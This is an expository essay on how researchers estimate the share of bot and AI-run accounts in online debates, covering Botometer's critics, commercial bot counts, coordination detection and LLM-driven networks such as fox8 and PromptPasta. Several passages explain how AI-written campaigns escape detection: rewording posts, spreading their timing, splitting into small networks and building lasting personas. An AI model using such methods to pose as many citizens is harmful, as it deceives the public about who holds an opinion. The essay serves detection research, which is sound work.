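Two of Botometer's developers and the inventor of the "digital DNA" method answered these critics in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They objected that members of Congress and Nobel laureates are poor test cases, because staff often run their accounts with dedicated software. They also accused Gallwitz and Kreil of changing the definition of a bot. Botometer's developers count partly automated accounts as bots, whereas the critics labeled news feeds and people who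 cross-posted from other apps as human.

The first objection is a fair criticism of the tests on prominent people. But Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians that Botometer had wrongly flagged in their study and found some automation in only one, who had linked her Facebook and Twitter accounts. Most of the others were inactive.

Differing definitions of a bot explain few of the 109 false positives among the German followers. Gallwitz and Kreil describe eight who had posted through games or other apps, and reclassifying all eight as bots would still leave 101 false positives. The critics' definition is also better for estimating support, because a woman whose phone game once tweeted her score is still one person with one opinion about AI.

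Cresci and colleagues also complained that Gallwitz and Kreil had inspected only 0.04% of the flagged followers. This objection is weak because a sample's precision depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the list it was drawn from. Their complaint that the critics treated suspended accounts as human is stronger, because platforms delete bots. But even if all 11 missing accounts in the vaccine sample had been bots, 116 of the 132 would still have been people.

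Critics of Hays and colleagues replied that a detector should never use a feature that was used to label the accounts, such as verification, and that it is unfair to compare a general tool with a rule fitted to one collection. This is sound advice for building a detector, but it does not resolve the problems with the benchmarks. Hays's MIT team used the rules to expose flaws in the collections and said explicitly that the rules would make poor detectors.

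The reply is more persuasive against the critics' broader conclusions. Gallwitz and Kreil relied on audits of a single tool to call the whole field fundamentally flawed and to say they had yet to see one credible malicious social bot. Cresci and colleagues point to cases where platforms independently removed accounts that researchers had identified as bots. They add that neither set of critics tested methods that examine groups of accounts instead of scoring them one at a time.

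Finding some real bots doesn't show what share of accounts are bots, though, and the two sides are closer on that question than their tone suggests. Cresci and colleagues describe bot detection as "nowhere near to being a solved problem". They also argue that nobody can draw a representative sample of bots, because operators hide and researchers know only some of the networks. If so, researchers can measure a detector's sensitivity only to the kinds of bots already caught.

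They nevertheless say that the estimate by Varol and colleagues that 9% to 15% of accounts were bots has held up, citing platforms' statements and transparency reports. In its dispute with Elon Musk, Twitter said that bots made up less than 5% of its "monetizable" users. Twitter's figure covers a different population, so it does not refute the estimate, but it is hard to see how it supports the estimate either.

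Both sides tell researchers to read a sample of the accounts a detector flags before publishing a number. *Social Bots* warns that labeling enough accounts to train a new classifier may often be impractical. Checking a hundred or so takes much less work and was enough to overturn the vaccine count.

### Percentages from detection companies

News reports now often take bot percentages from companies that sell monitoring services. In February 2026 Politico reported on the Israeli company Cyabra's analysis of 51 political posts by the rapper Nicki Minaj, who had begun to support Donald Trump. According to IBTimes UK's *Over 18,000 Bot Accounts Allegedly Boosted Nicki Minaj's Pro-Trump Posts on X*, Cyabra classified 18,784 of the 55,469 profiles that engaged with the posts as fake. It reported this as about 33% and compared it with an industry baseline of 7% to 10% for ordinary discussions.

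Cyabra expressed "85% confidence" in its identifications. If this means that 85% of the flagged profiles were fake, about 2,800 of them belonged to real people, and the share of profiles that were fake falls to 29%. If it means that the method classifies 85% of real people correctly, it would have flagged about 8,300 profiles even if every profile examined had been genuine. The article does not specify which meaning is correct or how Cyabra arrived at the number.

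The comparison with the baseline is the best part of Cyabra's case, because a constant error rate would inflate both figures. But fans of a famous rapper may not behave like participants in an ordinary discussion. Cyabra relied on signs such as bursts of posts lasting two or three hours and repeated keywords and emoji, which enthusiastic fans might also produce when their idol posts. Many of the flagged accounts had promoted Minaj's music before she turned to politics. Cyabra read that as a bot network put to a new use, but fans would have promoted her music too. Its chief executive said of conservative influencers who boosted her posts that "real human beings are behaving the exact same way".

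Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether Cyabra's count is right. Breitbart and other critics claimed that the flagged profiles included verified accounts, among them Trump's own. Cyabra had not publicly responded when IBTimes UK published its article. Politico did not name the person who commissioned the analysis. A Trump adviser dismissed it as a hoax, noting that two members of a Cyabra advisory council had business ties to Minaj's rivals. Those ties are a reason to want to see the list of flagged accounts, but they do not show that the count is wrong.

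The other widely repeated figure concerns Cracker Barrel, an American restaurant chain that changed its logo in August 2025. The monitoring company PeakMetrics examined 52,000 posts on X from the first 24 hours and flagged 44.5% of them as likely automated. Among posts calling for a boycott, the share was 49%. In late September, PYMNTS's *Gen AI Tools Lower Cost and Increase Frequency of Bot Attacks*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, stated that bot networks "authored about half" of the boycott posts on X. That version omits the word "likely" and the fact that the figure covered only the first day.

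The boycott figure is based on about 1,000 posts, according to Gizmodo, so the detector flagged roughly 490. PeakMetrics says some accounts repeated the boycott message 10 to 20 times each. If such accounts wrote all the flagged posts, there were between 25 and 49 accounts. Over the next two and a half weeks, the conversation grew to more than two million posts, and the flagged share fell to 24%.

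The company cites identical phrasing in 70% of the boycott posts as evidence of bots, but people also copy slogans. Its own detector flagged 49% of the boycott posts as automated. If both percentages refer to the same posts, at least a fifth of them repeated a stock phrase without being flagged. The detector also flagged 44.5% of all posts about the logo, so the boycott posts looked only slightly more automated than the conversation as a whole.

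PeakMetrics's public summary gives no error rate and no list of flagged accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil would disregard any bot count published without such a list. But publishing the list would also expose any real people on it to an accusation of being fake. A company could avoid that by letting outside researchers confidentially review a random sample of 100 flagged accounts and publishing how many turned out to belong to real people.

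## The view that coordination should be counted instead of automation

Bot detectors and the critics who audit them both judge accounts one at a time. Other researchers think it is better to examine groups of accounts. An account that posts about AI regulation twice a day, in ordinary English and with an ordinary profile picture, gives a reader no basis for judging whether it is genuine. But if fifty such accounts post the same sentence in the same minute, somebody is probably directing them.

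On this view, secretly directing a group of accounts misleads the public, whether or not software does the posting. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that everything such accounts post can be true. They deceive by making it look as if many citizens independently hold the same opinion, so fifty sockpuppets run by people exaggerate a movement as much as fifty bots do.

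Keller and colleagues also explained why these campaigns leave traces, using principal-agent theory, which economists apply when an employer cannot fully observe how hard an employee works. A sponsor can easily count accounts and posts, but checking whether each account has a believable personality takes time. Paid staff therefore tend to run dozens of accounts each and paste the same text into them. The sponsor can tell them to disguise this, but spreading posts out means fewer posts on the days that matter, and rewording each one takes working hours.

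### From shared links to clusters

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method for finding such groups. Researchers first guess what directed accounts would do that independent people would not. They then choose a trace of that behavior, such as links, hashtags, images, reposts or posting times, and build a table of how often each account used each item. After giving rare items more weight, they calculate how similar each pair of accounts is and connect only the most similar ones. The connected accounts form clusters, and someone should then read their posts.

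A common measure is cosine similarity. When accounts have shared each link only once, it equals the number of links two accounts have in common, divided by the square root of the product of their totals. If two accounts have shared 10 links each, 8 of them the same, their similarity is

8 / √(10 × 10) = 0.8

How strongly a score of 0.8 out of a maximum of 1 suggests coordination depends on which links the two accounts shared. Many pairs of strangers will score just as high if all 8 links lead to the day's main news stories about AI, but coincidence is unlikely if they lead to obscure pages that nobody else has shared.

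Weighting items by rarity is meant to separate these cases. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) gives each item a weight of ln(1 + *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a news story shared by 500 has a weight of 1.1, and a page shared by only two has a weight of 6.2.

| The 8 links in common | Each account's other 2 links | Unweighted similarity | Weighted similarity |
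|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | Obscure pages | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Obscure pages | News stories | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| News stories | News stories | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Weighting does not lower the similarity between two people who each share only the main news. Every link has the same weight, so the weights cancel out and the similarity is still 0.8, as the last row shows.

Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five sets of Twitter data. In tweets about the Hong Kong protests, they found 315 accounts in three clusters that kept posting the same images, one cluster for the protests and two against. They kept only the strongest 1% of ties between accounts in that case, and the strongest 0.5% for reposts about the Syrian civil war. A rule like this always keeps some ties, even if every account acted independently, so the number of "coordinated" accounts depends partly on the cut-off. They checked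 bot scores in three of the five cases, and in two of those, most of the coordinated accounts scored like humans.

### South Korea's secret service

Keller and colleagues took their ground truth from court records. Before South Korea's December 2012 presidential election, agents of the National Intelligence Service ran Twitter accounts to support the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye. An opposition politician discovered one of their offices on December 11. Prosecutors later found account lists in the agents' emails, and the court published 1,008 account names.

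The researchers looked for these accounts in a 10% sample of tweets from the second half of 2012 and found 702. The accounts were busiest during office hours and quieter at weekends, when ordinary users posted more, and they almost stopped posting once the story broke. Of their roughly 100,000 original tweets in the sample, about 45,000 also appeared on another of the agency's accounts. More than 85% of the duplicates appeared within a minute of each other, and over half in the same second. Court documents help explain this carelessness. Agents had to report how many tweets they had sent and how many followers they had gained, but nobody seems to have rewarded them for making the accounts convincing.

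Keller and colleagues then searched for accounts missing from the court's list. They clustered accounts that had posted or retweeted the same messages within a minute of each other, and flagged those in the same clusters as known accounts. They also added accounts that mostly retweeted the agency. This produced 834 suspects, more than the 702 known accounts in the sample. Like the known accounts, the suspects tended to post during office hours, and most later disappeared. When the researchers checked, less than 8% of the suspects were still active, compared with about 40% of a random sample of accounts. This is good evidence but not proof, since commercial spammers also copy posts and lose their accounts.

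The 702 known accounts wrote about 195,000 of the 75 million tweets in the sample, or 0.26%. Their share of tweets about the election was presumably higher, because the sample covered every subject. Neither share measures automation, because people ran many of the accounts.

*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) applied the one-minute test to 33 campaigns, nearly all from Twitter's disclosures. On average, the test caught 74% of the accounts. For the Russian campaign aimed at the US, it wrongly flagged only about 1% of a comparison group of ordinary users. Twitter may have found the campaigns by a similar method, which would make the 74% too high, though the South Korean list does not have this problem. The 1% may also be too low for a large debate. The test flags anyone who repeatedly matches any other account,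 so users in a larger group have more chances to be flagged, and the comparison group was only as big as the campaign.

### Real campaigns coordinate too

An advocacy group might email 20,000 members on the morning of a committee vote on an AI bill, with a link to the group's website and a suggested sentence. If 600 members have posted both by lunchtime, their text is identical, their timing is close, and hardly anyone else has shared the link, so the weighting makes them look even more suspicious. Yet they are 600 people with an opinion on the bill. As Tilly observed, movements try to display unity, and this method flags those that succeed.

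Pacheco and colleagues ran into the same problem. The largest cluster they found on one day before the 2018 US midterms was 404 accounts calling for stricter gun control. They used an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president whenever gun violence killed someone. Software wrote the posts, but the accounts apparently belonged to people who had chosen to use the app. Two other "coordinated" accounts had shared a list of candidates endorsed by an animal welfare group. The method also flags real people working from a script, such as influencers who copied one another's posts about AI chip bills.

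In *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020), Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues measured degrees of coordination instead of dividing accounts into coordinated and uncoordinated. They took the 1% of accounts that had retweeted most, 10,782 in all, and connected those with similar retweets. They then removed the weakest ties step by step to see how long each community held together. A community with a coordination value of 0.9 keeps most of its members even when only the strongest 10% of the network's ties remain.

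The Labour and Conservative communities each had a tightly coordinated core surrounded by many loosely coordinated users. Activists against the "loan charge", a tax on disguised pay, scored about 0.9 for coordination, women campaigning over changes to the state pension age about 0.8, and a group attacking Labour over antisemitism about 0.55. Bot scores were almost unrelated to coordination. The coordination score measures how organized a community is, but nobody can convert it into a number of fake people, and Nizzoli and colleagues did not try to separate authentic from inauthentic groups.

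Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a classifier to distinguish ten state-backed campaigns from members of the US Congress, British MPs, academics and random users. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the proportion of flagged cases that are correct, was 0.98 for new activity by campaigns in its training data. The score fell to 0.71 for campaigns and communities outside that data, mainly because of false positives.

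Schoch and colleagues, like Botometer's developers, considered politicians an unfair comparison. They tested a German campaign in which people urged others to get vaccinated against Covid-19, and found no more simultaneous copying than among random users. The German participants wrote in their own words, so the result suggests that looking for simultaneous copying won't wrongly flag movements whose supporters do the same. It might be more likely to flag the 600 members who pasted a suggested sentence.

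### What null models can rule out

One remedy is a null model, a simulation of what the data would look like if accounts acted independently but kept some of their ordinary habits. Silva and colleagues' null model preserves how active each account is and how popular each item is, but shuffles which accounts used which items. They compare two pairs of accounts from a Cuban operation, each with a similarity of about 0.74. Fewer than 1% of the simulations produced a similarity that high for the less active pair, compared with more than 90% for the very active pair. Two accounts that have each used hashtags 500 times will typically have a similarity above 0.9 by chance.

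Even so, the results varied widely across nine known operations. The best version of the method had an average AUC of about 0.75. It separated one Venezuelan operation from ordinary accounts almost perfectly (AUC 1.0 after rounding). For one Iranian operation the AUC was 0.34, which means the method usually rated ordinary accounts as more suspicious than fake ones.

*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) showed that how easily coordination can be detected depends heavily on what counts as chance. The study examined seven types of action, such as reposting or using a hashtag, in 26 known operations, which gave 199 sets of data. Under a null model that preserved little more than the period in which each type of action took place, the signal was strong enough in 84% of the sets to make the operation easy to detect. The figure was 54% when the model also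 allowed for each account's daily routine, and 36% when it instead allowed for bursts of interest in a particular post or link.

They also found that a dense cluster is weak evidence by itself. When their main method accounted for daily routines, it found a statistically significant cluster in 94% of the sets, but in only 56% did the accounts it picked out include significantly more of the operation's members than a random selection would. When they pooled all seven types of action and set the number of accounts to look for, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts the method returned belonged to the operation, depending on the null model.

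Comparison with ordinary users can overturn a finding. *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* described different governments' accounts as collaborating. According to Iannucci and colleagues, Pantè and colleagues added ordinary accounts as controls in 2025 and found no statistical evidence of coordination between states.

However, a null model cannot exclude the advocacy group's 600 members from the count of coordinated accounts, because they did act together. A model that treated the burst of interest in their link as ordinary popularity might exclude them, but it might also exclude a bot network pushing the same link.

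Telling a group's real members from a hired network takes evidence beyond their coordinated posts. The group may have published its email, and its members' accounts probably have years of posts about other subjects. A hired network may have accounts created in batches, shared logins or a contract with a sponsor. Platforms can see the logins, but outsiders usually cannot. In South Korea, the decisive evidence came from intelligence agents' computers. A real call to action can also attract fake accounts that copy its text, so checking a few accounts in a cluster does not show whether the rest are real.

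### Groups of accounts run by language models

The argument that disguise is expensive is weaker now that a language model can reword a message 500 times for almost nothing. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested how this affects detection. They used a model to write fictional campaigns for groups of 5 to 20 channels and inserted them into real data from up to 195 Telegram channels about conflict in the Middle East. Because they had created the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels belonged to each one.

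| Signal | AUC when the campaign leaves it | AUC after a simple disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 (reworded posts) |
| Posts within the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 (posts spread over six hours) |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 (vaguer claims, once a day instead of four times) |

Comparing meanings worked even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels in one of the quieter campaigns would have found at most one real member, even though the last figure in the table looks respectable. Catching 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign also meant flagging about 17% of genuine channels. The method wrongly flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels and none of the Israeli ones, although some of these groups were small. In a dispute over an AI bill, the side whose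 supporters mostly relay the same few newsletters could likewise look more coordinated.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran a simulation in which language models played the ordinary channels. Some of those channels repeated the campaign's claims, and the detector flagged many of them as part of the campaign. A count of real support should include people a campaign has persuaded, but this method may count them as fake.

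Language models can also coordinate without a script. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a small social network in which 10 AI agents promoted a candidate and a hashtag among 40 ordinary users, also played by AI. Just telling the 10 agents who their teammates were produced nearly as much coordination as having them meet regularly and vote on strategy. The agents' posts became more alike and they reshared the same material, so autonomous agents may still leave traces that a group-based method could detect. With only 50 accounts, the simulation is weak evidence of how visible those traces would be among thousands.

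The number of coordinated accounts can differ greatly from the number of automated ones, even where AI does the posting. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined 27,270 AI agents on Moltbook, a social network built for them, and found at least one sign of coordination in 3,734, or 13.7%. The automated share was 100% if every account was in fact run by an AI agent. The 13.7% is a loose count, because an agent could be included just for replying to its own posts.

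### Why a cluster count is a minimum

A count of coordinated accounts includes only those that coordinated in the way researchers looked for. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 Chinese-language accounts on X that had produced 495 million coordinated posts in about two years, but it counted only accounts that repeated identical or nearly identical text. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* found that known Chinese and Iranian campaigns from 2019 had shared the same links at nearly the same time at most slightly more often than the baseline.

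Other accounts post too little to test. Silva and colleagues started with 9,822 accounts that Twitter had attributed to the nine operations. Only about half had posted enough links, hashtags or retweets for the analysis, and in one Chinese operation 124 of 699 had.

Small groups can be undetectable even in principle. Iannucci and colleagues give each pair of accounts a score that averages zero when accounts act independently and rises as their timing becomes harder to explain by chance. For a small group of *k* accounts among *n*, they calculate that no test can reliably detect the group if its average score is below roughly

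√(2 ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1))

Among 10,000 accounts, the limit is about 0.47 for a group of 50 and 0.81 for a group of 20. An operator who splits one large network into several small, unconnected ones therefore makes each harder to find.

Given these omissions, a cluster count is a minimum for the number of fake accounts only if the clustered accounts are fake. If researchers find 60 coordinated accounts among 5,000 that support an AI bill, and a contract shows that one firm runs all 60, then at least 1.2% of the supporting accounts are inauthentic. The other 4,940 may all be genuine, or may include fakes that posted rarely or used a language model to vary their text. The 1.2% is a minimum for the automated share only if the firm used software to post. If the researchers find no clusters among the bill's opponents, the opponents may have fewer fake accounts or better disguised ones.

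## The view that AI-written accounts can no longer be counted from outside

Bot scores, hand audits and searches for coordination all require bots to differ from people in a way that outsiders can see. Some researchers argue that language models are erasing those differences. One operator could give 500 accounts different jobs, opinions and writing styles, and have each reply to real posts about an AI bill in different words. On this view, researchers might still find some of these accounts, but they can no longer estimate how many there are because they cannot tell what fraction they have missed.

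### How fox8 gave itself away

Early versions of ChatGPT often answered requests that broke its rules with a stock refusal containing the phrase "as an AI language model". A bot would post this refusal if its operator did not filter its output. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts between October 2022 and April 2023. Most of these accounts probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers, since 76 of the 100 checked by hand looked human. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites. Yang and Menczer found 1,140 accounts that linked to at least one of these sites, and named the network fox8 after one of them.

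The fox8 accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and most were over seven years old. They had 74 followers on average, posted a mix of tweets, replies and retweets, and often used stolen selfies. Botometer caught almost none of them at a cut-off of 2.5 on its scale of 0 to 5. Yang and Menczer had both helped develop Botometer, so they had no reason to make it look bad.

Software for detecting AI-written text did little better. GPTZero gave scores near zero even to the stock refusals. OpenAI's detector gave bots higher average scores than people, and with the best cut-off its F1 score was 0.84 on a test set of half bots and half people. When Yang and Menczer applied that cut-off to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it flagged 815 (41%). They read the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and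 the detector scored even "thank you" and "amen" above the cut-off.

Even the count of 1,140 is a minimum, because it leaves out any account in the network that never made the mistake of posting the phrase. Yang and Menczer compared fox8 with 7,972 other accounts that had posted it, and the two groups add up to exactly 9,112, the total found to have posted the phrase. Every fox8 account they counted had therefore posted it. They called fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg" and warned that other operators "may not be as careless".

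### The warning about swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), written for the journal *Science*, describes what a careful operator might do with newer models. Menczer is one of its 22 authors. The article defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words and tones, and adjust to people's reactions in real time. The agents need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

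Each of these abilities would weaken a method of counting. A search for coordination may miss agents that vary their language and posting times. Lasting identities make it harder to judge accounts by reading them, because an agent that has chatted about local football for two years before joining an argument over an AI bill has the kind of history that normally suggests a real supporter. Swarms could also like posts, which leaves no text to analyze. Schroeder and colleagues add that attackers could train a swarm to reproduce the statistical patterns of a genuine grassroots campaign.

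This is a forecast. The article presents the harms as conditional and does not report a swarm that anyone had observed and measured. Schroeder and colleagues still propose detection as the first line of defense, through continuous monitoring for unusual coordination, with public audits. They do not expect to stop every attack, but they want to make attacks more expensive. They assign much of this work to the platforms, asking companies to publish audited figures for bot traffic and give independent researchers access to data. These requests would be less urgent if researchers could get good estimates without the companies' help.

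### Two networks of reply accounts

Researchers have found political networks that used language models, though none as capable as the swarm in the article. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024), a Clemson University report, describes 686 accounts on X that had posted over 130,000 times since January 2024. The accounts posed as conservatives, backed Donald Trump and a North Carolina voter ID law, and took sides in two Republican primaries. Many also commented on sports, probably as camouflage. Linvill and Warren thought the aim was to make it look as if more real people supported the candidates and causes.

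Every post was a reply to somebody outside the network, so the accounts did not need followers. By mid-September 2024 the posts had received 3,131 likes and 2,453 reposts, about one reaction for every 23 posts. A typical reply still got several dozen views, which would put total views in the millions. The network would hardly have affected a measure of support based on likes, but someone who counted replies could have mistaken it for tens of thousands of people.

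Mistakes revealed the software here too. In May 2024 one account wrote to a senator that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. In June the operator switched to Dolphin, a model tuned to refuse fewer requests, whose output sometimes included the model's name or a note on how it had followed its instructions.

NBC News first reported a second network, according to Alethea, the monitoring company that investigated it. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) identified at least 400 accounts on X that praised members of the second Trump administration, again only in replies. Together they averaged 390 posts a day, or about one each. Alethea's software detected some of the coordination, but the varied wording made the rest of the network harder to find.

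Alethea relied mainly on other clues. The operator had created most of the accounts in batches on the same dates and reused some profile pictures. The accounts posted during American business hours and rarely on weekends. They kept calling the White House press secretary "honest" and "transparent", but sometimes misspelled her name. One account posted an error message, and Alethea got Google's Gemini to produce the same message word for word.

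The network later split between two sides, which makes it harder to measure the automated share of each. In July 2025 the Justice Department said it would not release a "client list" from the Jeffrey Epstein case. Within a cluster of about 140 accounts, some then defended the decision and others attacked Trump and his attorney general. Alethea attributes the split to the model echoing whatever people were saying online. A researcher who classified the accounts by their spring posts would have had some of them on the wrong side by summer.

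The first count of the network was also too low, or soon out of date. The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration* reports a later investigation by the research group Antibot4Navalny that covered more than 1,360 accounts. Alethea says this is the network it had first identified, and its original count was less than a third as large.

### Which signals still work

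The signals that researchers use to find bots differ in how vulnerable they are to language models. Some depend on the text of the posts, which a model can easily vary, and others depend on how operators set up and run the accounts.

| Signal | If a model writes varied, in-character posts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Weak for a single account, useful across a group | Botometer missed fox8; batches of new accounts exposed PromptPasta |
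| Posting rhythm | Weak if accounts post at different times | In the Telegram tests, a search for simultaneous posts then did no better than chance; PromptPasta still kept office hours |
| Duplicated wording | Mostly lost, though similar meaning can remain | Rewording defeated text matching on Telegram and hampered Alethea |
| Shared links | Strong, but only if accounts post links | Three websites exposed fox8; PromptPasta posted no links |
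| Network ties | Strong if the accounts support each other | Fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to reply to each other as a comparison group; the two reply networks addressed outsiders |
| Technical traces | Probably strong, but mostly hidden from outsiders | Logins and devices do not depend on the text |

New detectors provide some evidence that profile information is underrated. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined it with the order of an account's actions and the output of two AI-text detectors. The system correctly classified 98.5% of accounts in a collection of fox8 accounts and an equal number of human ones, and 97.5% in BotSim-24, a collection from a simulated social network. Profile information alone did equally well on the first and reached 99% on the second. If that held for live accounts, varying the wording of posts would do little to hide automated accounts.

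Wang and colleagues' system would probably do less well on bots from other networks. They trained it on 60% of the accounts in the fox8 collection and tested it on others from the same collection, so it had already seen hundreds of bots from the network it was looking for. The human accounts came from older research, with tweets collected years before ChatGPT. Hays and colleagues showed that a detector can learn to tell such collections apart without learning much about bots. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) similarly argues that random sampling inflates detectors' scores, and suggests testing them on real people who post as often as bots do. Older methods also did badly in Wang and colleagues' comparison. One based on digital DNA correctly classified 82% of the fox8 collection but only 53% of BotSim-24.

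Network ties may persist because agents have a reason to help each other. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, AI agents that knew who their teammates were formed denser networks, with more mutual interaction. But an account that reaches its audience by replying to popular posts, as those in both political networks did, has little need for ties to other bots.

Comparing the meaning of posts is the best remaining way to use their text, but it could become less effective as more real people write with AI. The Telegram study by Antonakaki and Ioannidis simulated an extreme case in which language models wrote the ordinary channels' posts as well as the campaign's. The typical ordinary channel's similarity to others was about 40 times higher than in the real data. The AUC for finding a reworded campaign fell from 1.00 to about 0.6, partly because the campaign's channels also published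 more ordinary posts. To catch 80% of the campaign's channels, the detector had to flag more than half of the 120 ordinary ones.

The effect should be smaller outside a simulation, because real people who write with AI will not sound as alike as agents that share one model and read the same news. But the blog readers who used Murphy's prompt to write to their MPs would all skew the comparison in the wrong direction.

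Technical traces do not have this problem, because rewording a post does not change the device or connection that sent it. Ali Ünlü, a researcher at the University of Virginia, says in UVA Today's *Is That Real?* that platforms have the technology to sort accounts by location and device type. In November 2025 X made a small part of its records public. *A new X update is pulling back the curtain on MAGA influencers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that a new feature revealed many influencers in Trump's political movement were operating from abroad. Location data can expose someone who falsely claims to live in Ohio, but it does not show whether a person or a program writes the posts.

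### Whether people can tell

Botometer's developers and its critics both relied on people to judge accounts by hand. If people cannot recognize AI-written accounts, hand-checking no longer reliably measures a detector's errors.

In *When Detection Fails* (2025), participants judged whether individual tweets were written by people or models. They were right 61.2% of the time when an ordinary model wrote the AI tweets, and 53.9% when the model had been fine-tuned to write like social media users. Guessing would have given about 50%. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) used whole Reddit-style discussions, and participants failed to identify the human one in 39% of cases, although the researchers had only prompted the models to behave like Reddit users. Some participants noticed that the AI users agreed with each other too much.

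*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people, who on average could not distinguish human writing from AI writing. Their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts but fell after about 30, as they increasingly called everything fake. An auditor reviewing 100 accounts might tire in the same way, although a profile provides more evidence than a news text.

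The most informative of these experiments also tested a computer on the same task. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, had 786 people work in teams of three by text chat, without telling them that some teammates were AI agents. Afterwards, the participants judged 32% of their AI teammates and 28% of their human teammates to be AI. They were suspicious of fast replies and scripted-sounding language, but neither cue helped them much in telling AI from human teammates.

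A classifier trained on the same chats had an AUC of 0.983. In teams with one AI member, it picked out the right one 95% of the time, using clues such as a more positive tone and fewer common words like "the" and "of". The AI agents had left plenty of evidence in their messages, and people had failed to use it. But Yan and colleagues knew which teammates were AI and could train the classifier on agents they had built themselves. Researchers studying an argument on X have no such labels, and the accounts may use several different models. (Estimating what share of a large set of posts is AI-written is a separate problem, since it does not require a verdict on each account.)

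People did better in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026). Participants chatted in groups that mixed people with AI agents, and correctly judged who was who 72.1% of the time. The agents wrote much longer messages than the people did, which may have helped. But half of the participants' positive identifications were wrong (a precision of 0.5). If both figures describe the same judgments, always giving the more common answer would also have been right 72.1% of the time. The participants still noticed real differences, since they correctly identified 66% of the less common group and, by the same arithmetic, wrongly put about 25% of the others in it.

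These participants saw only tweets, articles or short chats, whereas an auditor can also look at an account's creation date, followers and years of posts. Still, the experiments suggest that an audit like Gallwitz and Kreil's could today find no bots among 100 accounts even if several were automated. They do not undermine the original audits, which examined accounts from before ChatGPT.

### Cheap campaigns and careful ones

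The main reply to this view is that the AI campaigns found so far are not very good. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report by the monitoring company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine influence campaigns that used AI and concluded that it had increased their speed and scale while their quality stayed low. The Russian operation CopyCop set up more than 200 websites in 2025, and some of its articles and headlines contained the operators' instructions to the model. A network that disguised articles from Chinese state television left the broadcaster's logo on some of its images.

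Most of the campaigns attracted little engagement from real users. As of November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no "compelling evidence" of a sophisticated, large-scale AI campaign, although leaked documents suggested that the Chinese company GoLaxy was trying to build the tools for one. If operators are generally this careless, the networks researchers have exposed may be a good part of those that exist.

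The problem with this reply is that researchers often find the networks because their operators were careless. Researchers found Fox8 through refusals that its operator had failed to filter out. Elise Thomas, who found several dozen pro-Trump AI accounts on X in 2024, told DW (*AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election*, 2024) that she confirmed her suspicions by looking for "refusals and confessions". Campaigns found this way will look careless whether or not other campaigns are.

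Suppose 50 careless bots are posting about an AI bill and researchers catch 80% of them, or 40. If 1,000 careful bots join them and researchers catch only 0.5% of those, or 5, the number caught rises from 40 to 45 while the true number rises from 50 to 1,050. Nearly nine in ten of the caught bots are careless, even though careless bots make up less than 5% of the total. Researchers who saw only the 45 could not tell whether the total was closer to 50 or to 1,000.

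The example shows that careful networks could go unnoticed, but it doesn't show that they exist. There are reasons to think many operators don't take such care. Sponsors can easily count posts and often pay for volume, as Keller and colleagues argued, and the campaigns in *Cheap Tricks* kept producing poor material after better tools became available. The campaigns' low engagement is less reassuring. It suggests they persuaded few people, but a fake reply adds to the reply count even if nobody likes it. And if a careful network did attract real engagement, observers would probably mistake it for a popular movement.

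A better test would use evidence that does not depend on careless posts. Companies that run language models have such evidence because they can see how customers use them. In June 2025 OpenAI exposed a probable Chinese operation that had used ChatGPT to write posts and comments, and in 2026 it reported fake accounts among opponents of AI. But a company can see only what operators write with the models it runs, so OpenAI could not have seen anything that the Digital Yard Signs network wrote with Dolphin.

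## Whether known error rates can rescue an estimate

A detector that misjudges many accounts can still get the total right. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 of 305 accounts were bots and participants could report any account they suspected. They reported 77 accounts, of which only 42 were bots. The total was close to the true number of bots because the 38 bots they missed were nearly offset by the 35 other accounts they wrongly reported.

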